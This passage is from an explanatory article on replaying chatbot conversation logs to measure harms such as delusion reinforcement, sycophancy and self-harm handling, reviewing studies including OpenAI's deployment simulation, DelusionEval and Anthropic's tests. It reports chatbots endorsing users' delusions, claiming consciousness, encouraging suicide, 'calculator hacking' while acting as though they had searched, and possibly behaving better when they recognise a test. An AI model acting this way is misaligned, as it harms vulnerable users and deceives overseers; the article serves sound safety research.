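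The API name gpt-5-chat-latest also gave opposite results two months apart. Sam Paech, a co-author, had run the same opening messages in mid-August 2025 for his own test, Spiral-Bench. In that run, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative as positive behaviour. In early October, under the same model grader, it showed far more positive than negative behaviour. GPT-4o's scores were about the same on both occasions, so a change in the test probably doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI described the API name as pointing to the version "currently used in ChatGPT", so the company had probably changed the model behind it. A replay report therefore needs the date of the run as well as the model's name.

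Later comparisons confirm that the direction of the gap is unpredictable. Wang and colleagues sent identical questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between March and May 2026. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than the chat products. The largest gap was on a test of flattery, where Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28 points better through the API. Pu and colleagues asked 50 health questions three times in each setting. With GPT-5.3, 98% of ChatGPT's replies and 71% of the API's invited the user to continue, for example by asking a question. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 67% and 99%. An investigator therefore can't measure the gap on one model and use it to correct the results of another.

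### OpenAI's simulated deployments

Unlike outsiders, OpenAI can replay real conversations and check the result against the product itself. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying details and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. All the models were "Thinking" versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer.

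The method is a fixed-history replay on a very large scale. The team picks prefixes at random from conversations with the model then in service and uses the new model to generate the replies. A GPT-5 grader checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, then grades real conversations after the release in the same way to check the forecast.

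OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and actual rates across 60 forecasts for three models. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so an actual rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 7 or 15. For 13 rates of forbidden content that changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

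The team's main hypothesis nevertheless failed. They had expected their forecasts for GPT-5.4 to be more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay where it had been with GPT-5.2. They finalized the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at its results. The forecasts were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly less accurate on average.

The three categories closest to the harms discussed here were among those where the simple assumption did better. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

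| Category | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

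### Environment mismatch and differences in prefixes

Williams and colleagues found out where such errors came from by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period in service, after its release. Let $F$ be the original forecast, made with GPT-5.2's conversations, $C$ the rate in this second run, and $A$ the actual rate in ChatGPT. Then

$$\frac{F}{A}=\frac{C}{A}\times\frac{F}{C}.$$

The ratio $C/A$ compares the same model on the same kind of conversations inside and outside the test. If it differs from 1 by more than chance would explain, the test setup does not behave like the product, a problem called *environment mismatch*. The ratio $F/C$ keeps the model and the setup the same and changes only the conversations, so it measures the effect of using prefixes from an earlier model. The two errors can cancel. If the setup halves a rate and the old prefixes double it, the forecast will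 match the actual rate despite both errors.

Environment mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the setup alone must have reduced the rate at least eightfold. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a difference it has since corrected. A mismatched setup could matter more than the choice of prefixes because the users of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were only a few months apart and presumably asked for much the same things, while a behaviour that depends on a browser can almost vanish if the browser works differently in the test.

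Tools can be rebuilt with effort. In a separate experiment on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the team had another language model imitate the tools' responses. When a model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it at first chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, once the imitator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

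Unlike OpenAI, someone investigating a single harmful conversation has the actual prefix. If the log is complete, regenerating the next reply from it avoids the error that comes from using other people's conversations. Apart from grading errors, environment mismatch is then the main threat to the result, and it was the larger problem even for OpenAI, which had full access to its own systems.

Like any fixed-history replay, OpenAI's method stops after one new reply. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. Their claim concerns average rates across ordinary ChatGPT traffic, which a rare spiral over hundreds of messages hardly affects, so it doesn't justify stopping after one reply when investigating such a spiral.

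### Whether the model recognises a replay

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual, which would make the harm look rarer than it was. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it whether each was real or a test. It labelled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as tests. For the traditional tests in the comparison, such as coding exercises and invented scenarios designed to elicit deception, the figure was 98.9% to 100%.

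The team also searched the model's written reasoning, which users don't normally see, for remarks about being tested for its values. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of the deception scenarios. Real prefixes seem to avoid most of the problem, at least for this model and ordinary conversations. The result does not extend to conversations with a simulated user, whose messages may reveal the test. A recent model may also recognise a well-known case such as Brooks's conversation, because its training data may have included news coverage of it.

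### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Most investigators can't access a company's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. They had newer OpenAI models write a new last reply for about 100,000 of these conversations. In the version of this test that Williams and colleagues report, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When the grader could not see the model's private reasoning, which outsiders normally can't, the error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the increase could be due to chance.

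Some errors were much larger than these averages. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the predictions were within about a factor of 11 of the actual rate. About two thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, so they provide little evidence about long ones. The researchers also generated the replies with OpenAI's full safety system in place. Their result shows that old public conversations can partly replace recent private ones, but an outsider using the ordinary API would also face environment mismatch.

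### The same-model control

The first replay should therefore use the model that produced the original conversation. This *same-model control* tests the setup before anyone uses it to compare models. *DelusionEval* ran such a control with GPT-4o. If the rebuilt service behaves like the original, the recorded replies should look like typical samples of its output.

Suppose an investigator chooses $K$ points in the log and generates $m$ new replies at each. Let $X_k$ be 1 if the recorded reply at point $k$ was harmful and 0 if not, and let $\hat p_k$ be the share of new replies there that are harmful. The difference between the recorded and expected numbers of harmful replies, in standard errors, is roughly

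$$z=\frac{\sum_k (X_k-\hat p_k)}{\sqrt{(1+\frac{1}{m})\sum_k \hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}}.$$

A value above about 2 or below about -2 suggests a mismatch. The calculation works even though the replies in a conversation influence one another, because the investigator compares each recorded reply with new replies to the same prefix.

For example, suppose an investigator checks every tenth reply in a log of 400 replies and finds that 30 of these 40 endorse the user's delusion. The investigator then generates ten new replies at each of the 40 points, and half of the new replies endorse it. The expected number is then 20, the standard error is about 3.3, and $z$ is 3. The setup probably makes the model look safer than it was. Passing the test would be weaker evidence, because a test with 40 points can easily miss a difference of 15 percentage points.

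The investigator has to choose the points without looking at the replies. If they pick the 40 worst replies in the log, even a perfect reconstruction will appear to fail, because all 40 recorded replies were chosen for being harmful. Choosing every tenth reply reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because people examine a log when the conversation ended badly, and such conversations probably contain more than their share of replies that were harmful by chance. OpenAI avoids the problem by sampling at random from all conversations. An outsider can reduce it by including harmless conversations that the same user had with the same model in the same weeks.

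If the control fails, the investigator can restore or change one component at a time and rerun the control. With enough attempts, though, some combination of settings will match by luck. The investigator can reduce this risk by adjusting the setup on half of the points and testing it on the other half.

### When the original model is gone

The control can no longer be run properly for many of the conversations that prompted this research. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February. The two API names that Kirgis and colleagues tested are no longer available either. Access to chatgpt-4o-latest ended the same month, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, and OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* lists 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-5-chat-latest.

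Some related models will remain available for a short time. OpenAI lists 11 December 2026 as the last day for the dated version of GPT-5 and 14 January 2027 for two dated versions of GPT-4o from 2024. OpenAI continued to change the GPT-4o in ChatGPT in 2025, so neither of those versions reliably matches the model a user had in May of that year. The company says that some customers may be able to arrange dedicated access after a shutdown. Investigators who expect to need a model should ask about this, or run their controls, before its shutdown date.

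If the original model version is no longer available, a related version can sometimes replace it. The investigator can run the control with the related version, and if its replies match the recorded ones at points across the log, it is a reasonable substitute for estimating per-reply rates in that conversation. It might still behave differently from the original in a conversation that took another course.

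The log also allows a limited estimate without any replay. If 30 of 40 evenly spaced replies endorsed a delusion, the original system's average chance of doing so at those points was about 75%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. This estimate has the same bias towards conversations that ended badly and, like a fixed-history replay, covers only the histories that occurred.

Without the original model or a tested substitute, an investigator can still report how a current model responds to the old history. For example, they could report that a named version, reached through the API on a given date with a stated system prompt, endorsed the delusion in 12 of 100 replies to that history. This would not be enough evidence to claim that the original would have done so 12% of the time, or that the company has reduced the rate to 12%. An investigator can also compare several current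 models in the same setup, but the models may rank differently in the chat products. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the correlation between the systems' rankings through the API and in the chat products averaged only 0.52.

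## Replaying the recorded history and generating one new reply

A fixed-history replay is the simplest kind to run, because the model writes only one reply at a time and nobody has to stand in for the user. It has five steps:

1. Cut the transcript just after a user message, so that the prefix ends with the user's words.
2. Send the prefix to the model, with whatever system prompt, memory and settings the investigator has rebuilt.
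3. Generate several replies to that prefix, each in a separate request.
4. Have the grader score every reply against the definition of harm chosen beforehand.
5. Set the new replies aside, go back to the recorded text and cut it after the next user message.

Because of the last step, each prefix is text the real user had on screen, and no new reply can affect a later one.

The result is a *per-reply rate*, the share of new replies that show the harmful behaviour, given the prefixes used. Measuring the rate at one particular moment takes many replies. With a true rate of $p$ and $m$ replies, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. At a true rate of 20%, that is about 13 percentage points for ten replies and 4 for 100. If none of ten replies is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

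To estimate an average over the whole conversation, cutting it at more points is better than generating more replies at each point. Generating ten replies at each of 20 points takes about as much compute as generating one at each of 200, but the second plan covers ten times as many points. However, a single reply gives almost no information about the point it came from.

Long logs are expensive to replay because each replay resends the whole conversation up to the chosen point. A log of 400 exchanges at 280 words each contains 112,000 words, but generating one new reply to each user message means sending about 22 million words in total.

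### DelusionEval

*DelusionEval*, which Jared Moore and others published in August 2026, applies this procedure to real conversations from 18 of the people whose logs Stanford had collected. The team split the logs into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages and looked for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. For each behaviour, they took the windows where it was most frequent, starting with the top tenth and going lower if it was rare. GPT-5.1 helped pick windows that made sense without the earlier conversation. Eight researchers then read the candidates and kept up to 50 per behaviour. This produced 677 histories, 589 of them unique, because one window could serve for several behaviours.

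The team generated only one reply per prefix, so a window with ten user messages produced ten replies from each model. GPT-5.1 graded the replies. On the same 16 behaviours, it had agreed with the majority of human readers on 79.8% of items, with a kappa of 0.51, which is only moderate agreement. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little. The researchers had also set the cutoffs to maximise the share of the grader's flags that were correct, so it probably missed some milder cases.

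The table shows three of the behaviours for some of the models. Each figure is a percentage of the replies in the windows chosen for that behaviour.

| Source of the replies | Endorses a delusion | Discourages self-harm | Facilitates self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4 | 28.0 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 36.7 | 30.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 47.4 | 0.0 |
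| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 52.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 37.4 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 37.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.4 did best on all three measures. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, seldom endorsed a delusion and never facilitated self-harm, but it hardly ever discouraged self-harm, so one measure isn't enough to judge a model.

Some newer and larger models did worse than older or smaller ones. The rate for the four delusional behaviours combined rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for its successors GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed friendship, romantic interest or a unique bond with the user in 27.0% of replies, about twice as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Having GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering made no clear difference.

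In the self-harm columns, the windows for discouraging self-harm come from only six participants, and those for facilitating it from five. The team chose windows in which the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, but scored the replies to every user message in them, including messages about other things. Some of the 30% of GPT-5.4 replies scored as failing to discourage self-harm may therefore have been to messages that didn't call for discouragement.

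### Why the original model scored lower the second time

GPT-4o's new replies in the table endorsed delusions less than half as often as the original replies, although GPT-4o had written at least 64% of the originals. The gap is similar for broader groups of behaviour. Delusional behaviour appeared in 50.3% of the new replies and 86.2% of the originals, and facilitation of self-harm or violence appeared in 6.7% and 11.7%.

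The *DelusionEval* project page offers two explanations. One is that the team deliberately selected harmful conversations. The other is that the replay lacked parts of the original service, such as ChatGPT's system prompt, its memory of other conversations and the exact model version.

Selection alone can produce a large drop. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies. At 900 points in its conversations it has a 5% chance of writing something harmful, and at the other 100 it has a 60% chance. On average 45 replies from the first group and 60 from the second will turn out harmful, which makes 105. An investigator who collects those 105 replies and reruns the same chatbot at the same points should expect

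$$\frac{45\times 0.05+60\times 0.60}{105}=\frac{38.25}{105}\approx 0.36.$$

The rate has fallen from 100% to 36%, although the chatbot has not changed. The 45 harmful replies from low-risk points were in the collection by chance, and rerunning those points seldom produces another harmful reply. If the investigator had rerun all 1,000 points, the rate would have stayed at about 10.5%.

In general, if the chance of harm varies from point to point with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, rerunning only the points where harm occurred gives an expected rate of

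$$\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

How far the rate falls depends on how much chance contributed to the original harm. It falls all the way to the average if every point carries the same risk ($\sigma^2 = 0$), and not at all if every reply was either certain to be harmful or certain not to be. *DelusionEval* selected whole windows rather than single replies, which reduces the drop but doesn't eliminate it.

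The protective behaviours offer a rough way to tell the two explanations apart. The team also selected windows in which the original chatbot had discouraged violence, so the rerun should discourage violence less often if selection explains the gap, and more often if the replay setup made GPT-4o safer. The rerun discouraged violence in 7.2% of replies, compared with 19.1% of the originals. For self-harm, the rates were almost the same, at 30.0% in the rerun and 28.0% in the originals. This evidence weakly favours selection, as the violence windows come from only four people. Kirgis and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o reinforced delusions more strongly through the API than in ChatGPT also suggests selection, because it is the opposite of what we would expect if missing conditions explained the drop.

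Missing conditions could still explain part of the result. The rerun used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the 2025 update that made the model flatter its users heavily. Running the same version on randomly chosen windows from the same logs would remove the selection effect and so separate the two explanations much better.

The drop matters most for claims that a newer model is safer. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour is 70.6 points lower than the rate in the original transcripts and only 34.7 points lower (95% interval 27.7 to 41.6) than the rate in GPT-4o's new replies to the same prefixes. GPT-5.4 is clearly better, but about half of the apparent improvement disappears when both models go through the same replay.

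An investigator with a single log can avoid the same problem by choosing the points based on what the user wrote, regardless of how the chatbot replied. For example, they could choose every message that mentions suicide or asks for a reality check.

### What more history does to the next reply

*DelusionEval* tested whether 20 messages of history were enough by adding earlier messages from the same conversations before the windows. With 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

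However, the 41.1% includes only windows with at least 350 messages before them, while the 30.0% includes all windows. Windows from deep in a long conversation may be harder to handle anyway. The researchers also published comparisons that used the same windows throughout for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm.

They also checked whether longer histories mattered only because those histories contained more examples of the same behaviour. After allowing for that, each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour and lowered the rate of discouraging harm, both by about 4 percentage points. The additional messages had no clear effect on flattery or on facilitating harm.

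The team could not reliably remove identifying details from the long histories and did not release them, so outsiders can't repeat the long-history test. The short windows are available to researchers who sign Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026), which forbids trying to identify the participants. The released set has 725 windows and 18 behaviours, while the published scores are based on 677 and 16, so a new run may not match those scores exactly.

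Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, found that more history can also make a model safer. This is the study from the City University of New York and King's College London that 404 Media covered. They used role-play only to create the history, then compared five models with a fixed-history replay. In September 2025, one of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-5 Instant. The turn count seems to include each side's messages separately. By the end, Lee believed that reality was a computer simulation he could edit. ChatGPT had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and helped him keep a log of the evidence.

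On 16 December 2025, the researchers gave each model none of this history, the first 50 turns or all 116, and then a test message. In one message Lee planned to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another he described suicide as a butterfly leaving its chrysalis. Each model received 12 of the messages with all three lengths of history, and another four only with the full history because they made no sense without it. The five models therefore produced $5\times3\times12+5\times4=200$ replies. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as referring Lee to other people for help.

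GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half of it and 2.12 with all of it. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, and its increase was not statistically clear. By contrast, with 50 turns of history, Claude Opus 4.5's average protective score rose from 1.96 to 2.79 and GPT-5.2 Instant's from 1.71 to 2.71.

Conversation history can make a model's reply safer. Asked without any history for experiments to test whether reality is a simulation, GPT-5.2 suggested some tests of perception, since the request could have come from someone who enjoys philosophy. After 50 turns of Lee's conversation, it refused the same request and warned him that his interpretations were becoming fixed and self-reinforcing. Testing with single messages would have understated GPT-5.2's safety in a long conversation and overstated GPT-4o's.

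These results seem to conflict with *DelusionEval*, where GPT-5.4 did worse as the history grew. One possible explanation is that the first few dozen messages help a capable model recognize that something is wrong, but hundreds more gradually weaken its response. *DelusionEval*'s shortest histories already contained up to 20 messages, so GPT-5.4 may have had most of that early benefit from the start. Claude's protective score in the other study also fell from 2.79 at 50 turns to 2.47 at 116. But the two studies used different models and conversations, and nobody seems to have tested one model across the whole range of history lengths.

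Nicholls and colleagues generated only one reply for each combination of model, depth and test message. They checked whether one was enough by generating five more for two of the 200 combinations. Claude took the same position every time. Grok's original reply to the chrysalis message had encouraged suicide, and four of its five new replies also affirmed the idea, while one hedged. The check was small, and a model with only a 61% chance of taking a given position would still take it in all six replies about once in 20 tries. The averages over 12 messages are more reliable than any single reply, so the split between the two groups of models is probably real. A quotation from one reply shows only that the model can produce such a reply.

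The design also can't separate the effect of the history's length from the effect of its content. The later turns added Lee's grandiosity and the chatbot's claims to be conscious, and the researchers acknowledge that an equally long but ordinary conversation would probably not have had the same effect. The raters did not know which model had written a reply, but they knew how much history came before it, which may have influenced their scores.

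### Anthropic's two kinds of test

In *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (December 2025), Anthropic published both fixed-history and simulated results for the same models. For the fixed-history test, which Anthropic calls *prefilling*, its newer models continued real conversations that users of older Claude models had submitted through the feedback button. In the simulated conversations, the tested model wrote all of the chatbot's replies. The table shows the percentage of appropriate responses on suicide and self-harm. The first column covers only messages that posed a clear risk.

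| Model | Single message | Simulated conversation | Continuation of a real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6 | 86 | 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 | 78 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2 | 56 | 36 |

The three models perform almost equally on single messages but differ widely on real conversations. Anthropic calls continuing a real conversation the harder test, because the model reads the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Yet Opus 4.5 did slightly better on it than in simulated conversations, by 5 points. The two tests used different conversations, so this difference does not show that recovering from a harmful course is easier for Opus 4.5 than avoiding one. It is consistent with Nicholls and colleagues' finding that the same model became more protective once it had some conversation history.

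In simulated conversations that ran to dozens of exchanges, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both encouraging delusions and *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear. But when the newer models had to continue real conversations in which an older Claude model might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%.

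Both results can be true, because a model can be good at staying out of trouble and bad at getting out of it. Let $f$ be the chance that a chatbot slips into sycophancy in any one exchange, and $g$ the chance that it corrects itself in any one exchange after slipping. If these chances stay constant, its long-run share of sycophantic replies is

$$\frac{f}{f+g}.$$

Suppose one model has a 0.5% chance of slipping into sycophancy at each exchange and, once sycophantic, a 10% chance of recovering. It will be sycophantic about 5% of the time. Another model with a 5% chance of slipping and a 37% chance of recovering will be sycophantic about 12% of the time. The first model is better for most users but worse for someone already caught in a spiral, because each episode lasts ten exchanges on average instead of about three. The slip rates are invented, and a real chatbot's chance of recovering probably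 shrinks with every further sycophantic reply.

The 10% figure is also hard to interpret because some of the test conversations may have contained little to correct. Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations and did not select those in which the old model had behaved badly. The company attributes the low score to a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which users could find excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5.

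Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports tests on suicide and self-harm that use single messages and conversations with a simulated user, but no real conversations. In the simulated conversations, the model behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases through the API without a system prompt, and in 94% on claude.ai with one. The 60% isn't comparable with Opus 4.5's 86%, because Anthropic updates the test between releases. The gap between 60% and 94% is also relevant to fixed-history replays, because *DelusionEval*, Nicholls and colleagues and Anthropic's own tests of December 2025 all left out the chat products' system prompts. Their rates may therefore be well above or below what users of those products would have seen.

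### Continuing from another model's words

When investigators use a fixed-history replay to compare models, each new model must continue from words it might never have written. GPT-5.4 did not help build any of the delusions in *DelusionEval*, yet the prefixes present the old chatbot's replies as its own. The researchers acknowledge that this may put a model in situations its own conversations would never reach, where it may behave atypically. The newspaper's takeover test of Claude and Gemini had the same weakness. The problem is smaller in OpenAI's deployment simulation because the prefixes come from the model that the new one is about to replace.

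The objection is weak when the investigator reruns the model that wrote the original conversation, because that model did produce the history, and its next reply is what the investigator wants to know about.

There are still good reasons to test other models on a bad history. Nicholls and colleagues point out that chatbots make mistakes they need to recover from, and that users can continue a conversation after the company has changed the model, leaving a safer model to deal with what an earlier one wrote. ChatGPT could also switch models within a conversation once OpenAI began passing sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The models in their study behaved differently even when given the same history. Given all 116 turns, GPT-4o told Lee that it was an emerging mind, while Claude usually broke off the shared story, admitted its part in it and urged him to talk to someone he knew.

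This defence justifies a narrower claim than people often make. A fixed-history replay can show that GPT-5.4 seldom endorses a delusion that GPT-4o has been encouraging, but not how often GPT-5.4 would have encouraged one itself.

A low rate of endorsement is still more informative than a high one. If a model rarely endorses a delusion even after 20 messages full of endorsements, it is unlikely to build such a history on its own, because it would have to make the first endorsement and then keep going. A high rate, such as Grok 4.20's 62.3%, might mean that the model readily starts endorsing delusions, or only that it follows whatever came before. But the inference from a low rate assumes that a bad history makes a model worse, and it made GPT-5.2 better. A model like that could respond well to an obvious delusion and still be too accommodating in the first few messages, so an investigator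 should also test early points in the log, before anything has gone wrong.

Recovery also takes more than one good reply. If a new model tells the user that the discovery isn't real, the procedure sets that reply aside before the user can object. Brooks kept asking for reality checks, so a chatbot that corrected him once would have had to correct him again. Reviewers who read Fable 5.1's simulated conversations for Anthropic found that it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, which wouldn't show up in a test of single replies.

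## What happens after the first reply that differs

To find out whether a correction lasts, an investigator has to keep the new reply in the conversation and continue from there. A recorded-user replay does this by sending the user's original messages, so nobody has to play the user.

The user's recorded messages soon stop fitting the chatbot's new replies. Suppose a user writes that they haven't slept since Tuesday and are thinking of switching off their phone so nobody can reach them. In the recorded conversation, the chatbot replied that some time alone sounded healthy, and the user then wrote, "Thanks for agreeing. It's off now. What do I tell my sister?" In the replay, the chatbot urges the user to keep the phone on and call a friend that night, but the next user message is still the recorded one, thanking it for agreeing.

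The model must now answer someone who seems not to have read its last message. It may repeat its advice, drop it and help with the sister, or treat the user as confused and become more careful. None of these responses shows how the conversation would have gone with the real user, who might have called the friend and closed the chat, or argued for an hour.

The reply about calling a friend is the divergence point. A recorded-user replay of a long log is almost certain to diverge. If each new reply has only a 1% chance of differing in a way that matters, about 5% of replays will get through 300 exchanges without diverging. If the chance is 5% per reply, more than half will have diverged by the 14th exchange.

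### How often recorded messages stop making sense

Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) described this problem in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, a study of systems that answer a series of questions about a text. The test conversations came from pairs of people, one asking questions and the other answering from a text that the first could not see. The usual test gave a system each recorded question with the earlier human answers, so its own mistakes never affected what came next. When the team put the best system's own answers into the history instead and read 100 conversations, they found 23% of the recorded questions had become invalid.

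They sorted the invalid questions into three kinds:

- In 44.0%, a word no longer referred to anything. The recorded answer to a question about a band's first song was its title, and the next question was "How did it fare?" The system had failed to name a song.
- In 39.1%, the question didn't fit the conversation. One asked whether a preacher had retired after his mumps diagnosis, although the system had not mentioned mumps.
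- In 16.9%, the question still made sense but its correct answer had changed. "This change in crew" now meant a different musician's departure.

In 37.0% of the cases with a missing reference, the system had caused it by giving a different but correct answer to an open question. Likewise, if a chatbot suggests calling a brother when the original suggested a friend, the next recorded message may no longer fit, even though the new reply is no safer or more dangerous than the original.

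The team tried to fix this by rewriting the questions. A program worked out what each pronoun or phrase referred to, once with the recorded answers as history and once with the system's own. If the two results differed, it replaced the phrase with the original name, so that "it" became the title of the song. The program caught 72% of the invalid questions of the kind it was designed to detect, and 72% of the questions it flagged were invalid. But the rewriting hardly changed the scores. The best system scored 67.7 with the recorded answers, 61.2 with its own, and 61.9 with its own answers and rewritten questions.

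This kind of rewriting restores a missing name, but it cannot restore an event that did not happen in the replay. Replacing "it" with "my phone" in the invented example would still leave the user thanking the chatbot for agreeing.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 count on real crisis conversations with a current chatbot, but newer work gives an idea of what such a count might find. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 classify later user messages in public chats about subjects such as coding, science and creative writing. It labelled 36.4% as self-contained requests, which would make sense after any reply. Another 30.5% were follow-ups with concrete feedback, such as asking for Python instead of Java, and 33.1% were follow-ups without any, such as "Reflect on your response." Many follow-ups refer to the user's own earlier messages,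 so they would also make sense after a different reply. But people who confide in a chatbot presumably respond to its replies more often than people who want code.

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, come closest to a current count of how often scripted user messages don't fit the replies before them. They sent the same 25 messages to six models, whatever the models replied. The invented user wants help with everyday things, such as a caption for holiday photos, while mentioning signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Claude Fable 5 read 30 of the conversations, and one of the researchers reviewed the messages it flagged. Of the 750 user messages, 55 (7.3%) did not quite follow from the previous reply, and none was jarring enough to affect the conversation.

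Replaying a real log would probably work less well. The researchers wrote messages that suit almost any reply, such as "make it less cheesy", whereas a recorded user was writing to one particular chatbot. They also reviewed only the messages that Fable 5 flagged, so the count leaves out any it missed.

Sending identical messages makes it easier to compare models or conditions. In the same study, the user mentioned five warning signs either in one message or spread over 21. GPT-5.5 met the standard set by experienced support workers in 59% of conversations when the signs came together and in 3% when they were spread out. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 97% and 87%. The user could not have caused these differences by reacting differently to each model. But as Peart and colleagues acknowledge, when a model asked how the user was feeling, the user replied about the task. A replay of a crisis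 has the same flaw, because the user won't answer a chatbot that asks whether they are safe.

### How recorded messages pull a new model towards the old result

A recorded message can distort the result even when it makes sense. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TurnFlow* with conversations in which a simulated user's requirements change or grow. In one, a beginner's stock spreadsheet gradually turns into a system for a whole company, and the user finally asks for a plan to build it within a couple of months. The model passes if it recognises that this is unrealistic.

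The researchers picked pairs of models in which one had passed a scenario and the other had failed it, each in its own conversation with the simulated user. They then reran one model with the user messages from the other model's conversation. This time, 45.8% of the models that had failed passed, and 54.2% of those that had passed failed. When a model received the user messages from its own conversation, its result changed only 3.6% of the time. Because the researchers chose pairs that disagreed, some would move towards agreement by chance, but the 3.6% rate suggests that chance explains little of the shift.

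The effect was even larger when the model also received the other model's replies and wrote only the last one, as in a fixed-history replay. In that setup, 62.5% of the failures became passes and 60.4% of the passes became failures.

Across 200 test cases, models passed 35.0% with recorded user messages and 36.5% with a simulated user who reacted to the models' replies. These averages don't show the effects described above, and someone who saw only them would conclude that recorded messages do no harm.

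A chatbot's replies influence what the user writes next. Brooks, for example, grew more certain about chronoarithmics as ChatGPT praised his ideas, and his messages show that certainty. Sending them to a newer model therefore probably biases the replay towards the original outcome. The problem is smaller with the original model, at least in short tasks, but over hundreds of exchanges that model will also write replies that the recorded user never saw.

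### Changing one message and replaying the rest

Recorded-user replay can also help show which of a chatbot's messages mattered. The most detailed study of this kind is *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026). It used tasks from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), which split problems in maths, programming and similar subjects into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. Models did much worse this way than when they received the whole problem at once.

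The 2026 team ran these conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-4o. They looked for failures, meaning cases in which a model had solved the problem from a single message but not from the pieces, or had scored clearly lower with the pieces. Of 977 such conversations they selected 237, spread across models and types of task. They then did the following with each one:

1. Replace one of the chatbot's earlier messages with the word "Acknowledged" and leave everything before it unchanged.
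2. Send the user's remaining recorded messages in order and let the model write all the later replies anew.
3. Score the final answer and compare it with the original score.
4. Restore the message and repeat the procedure with the next one.

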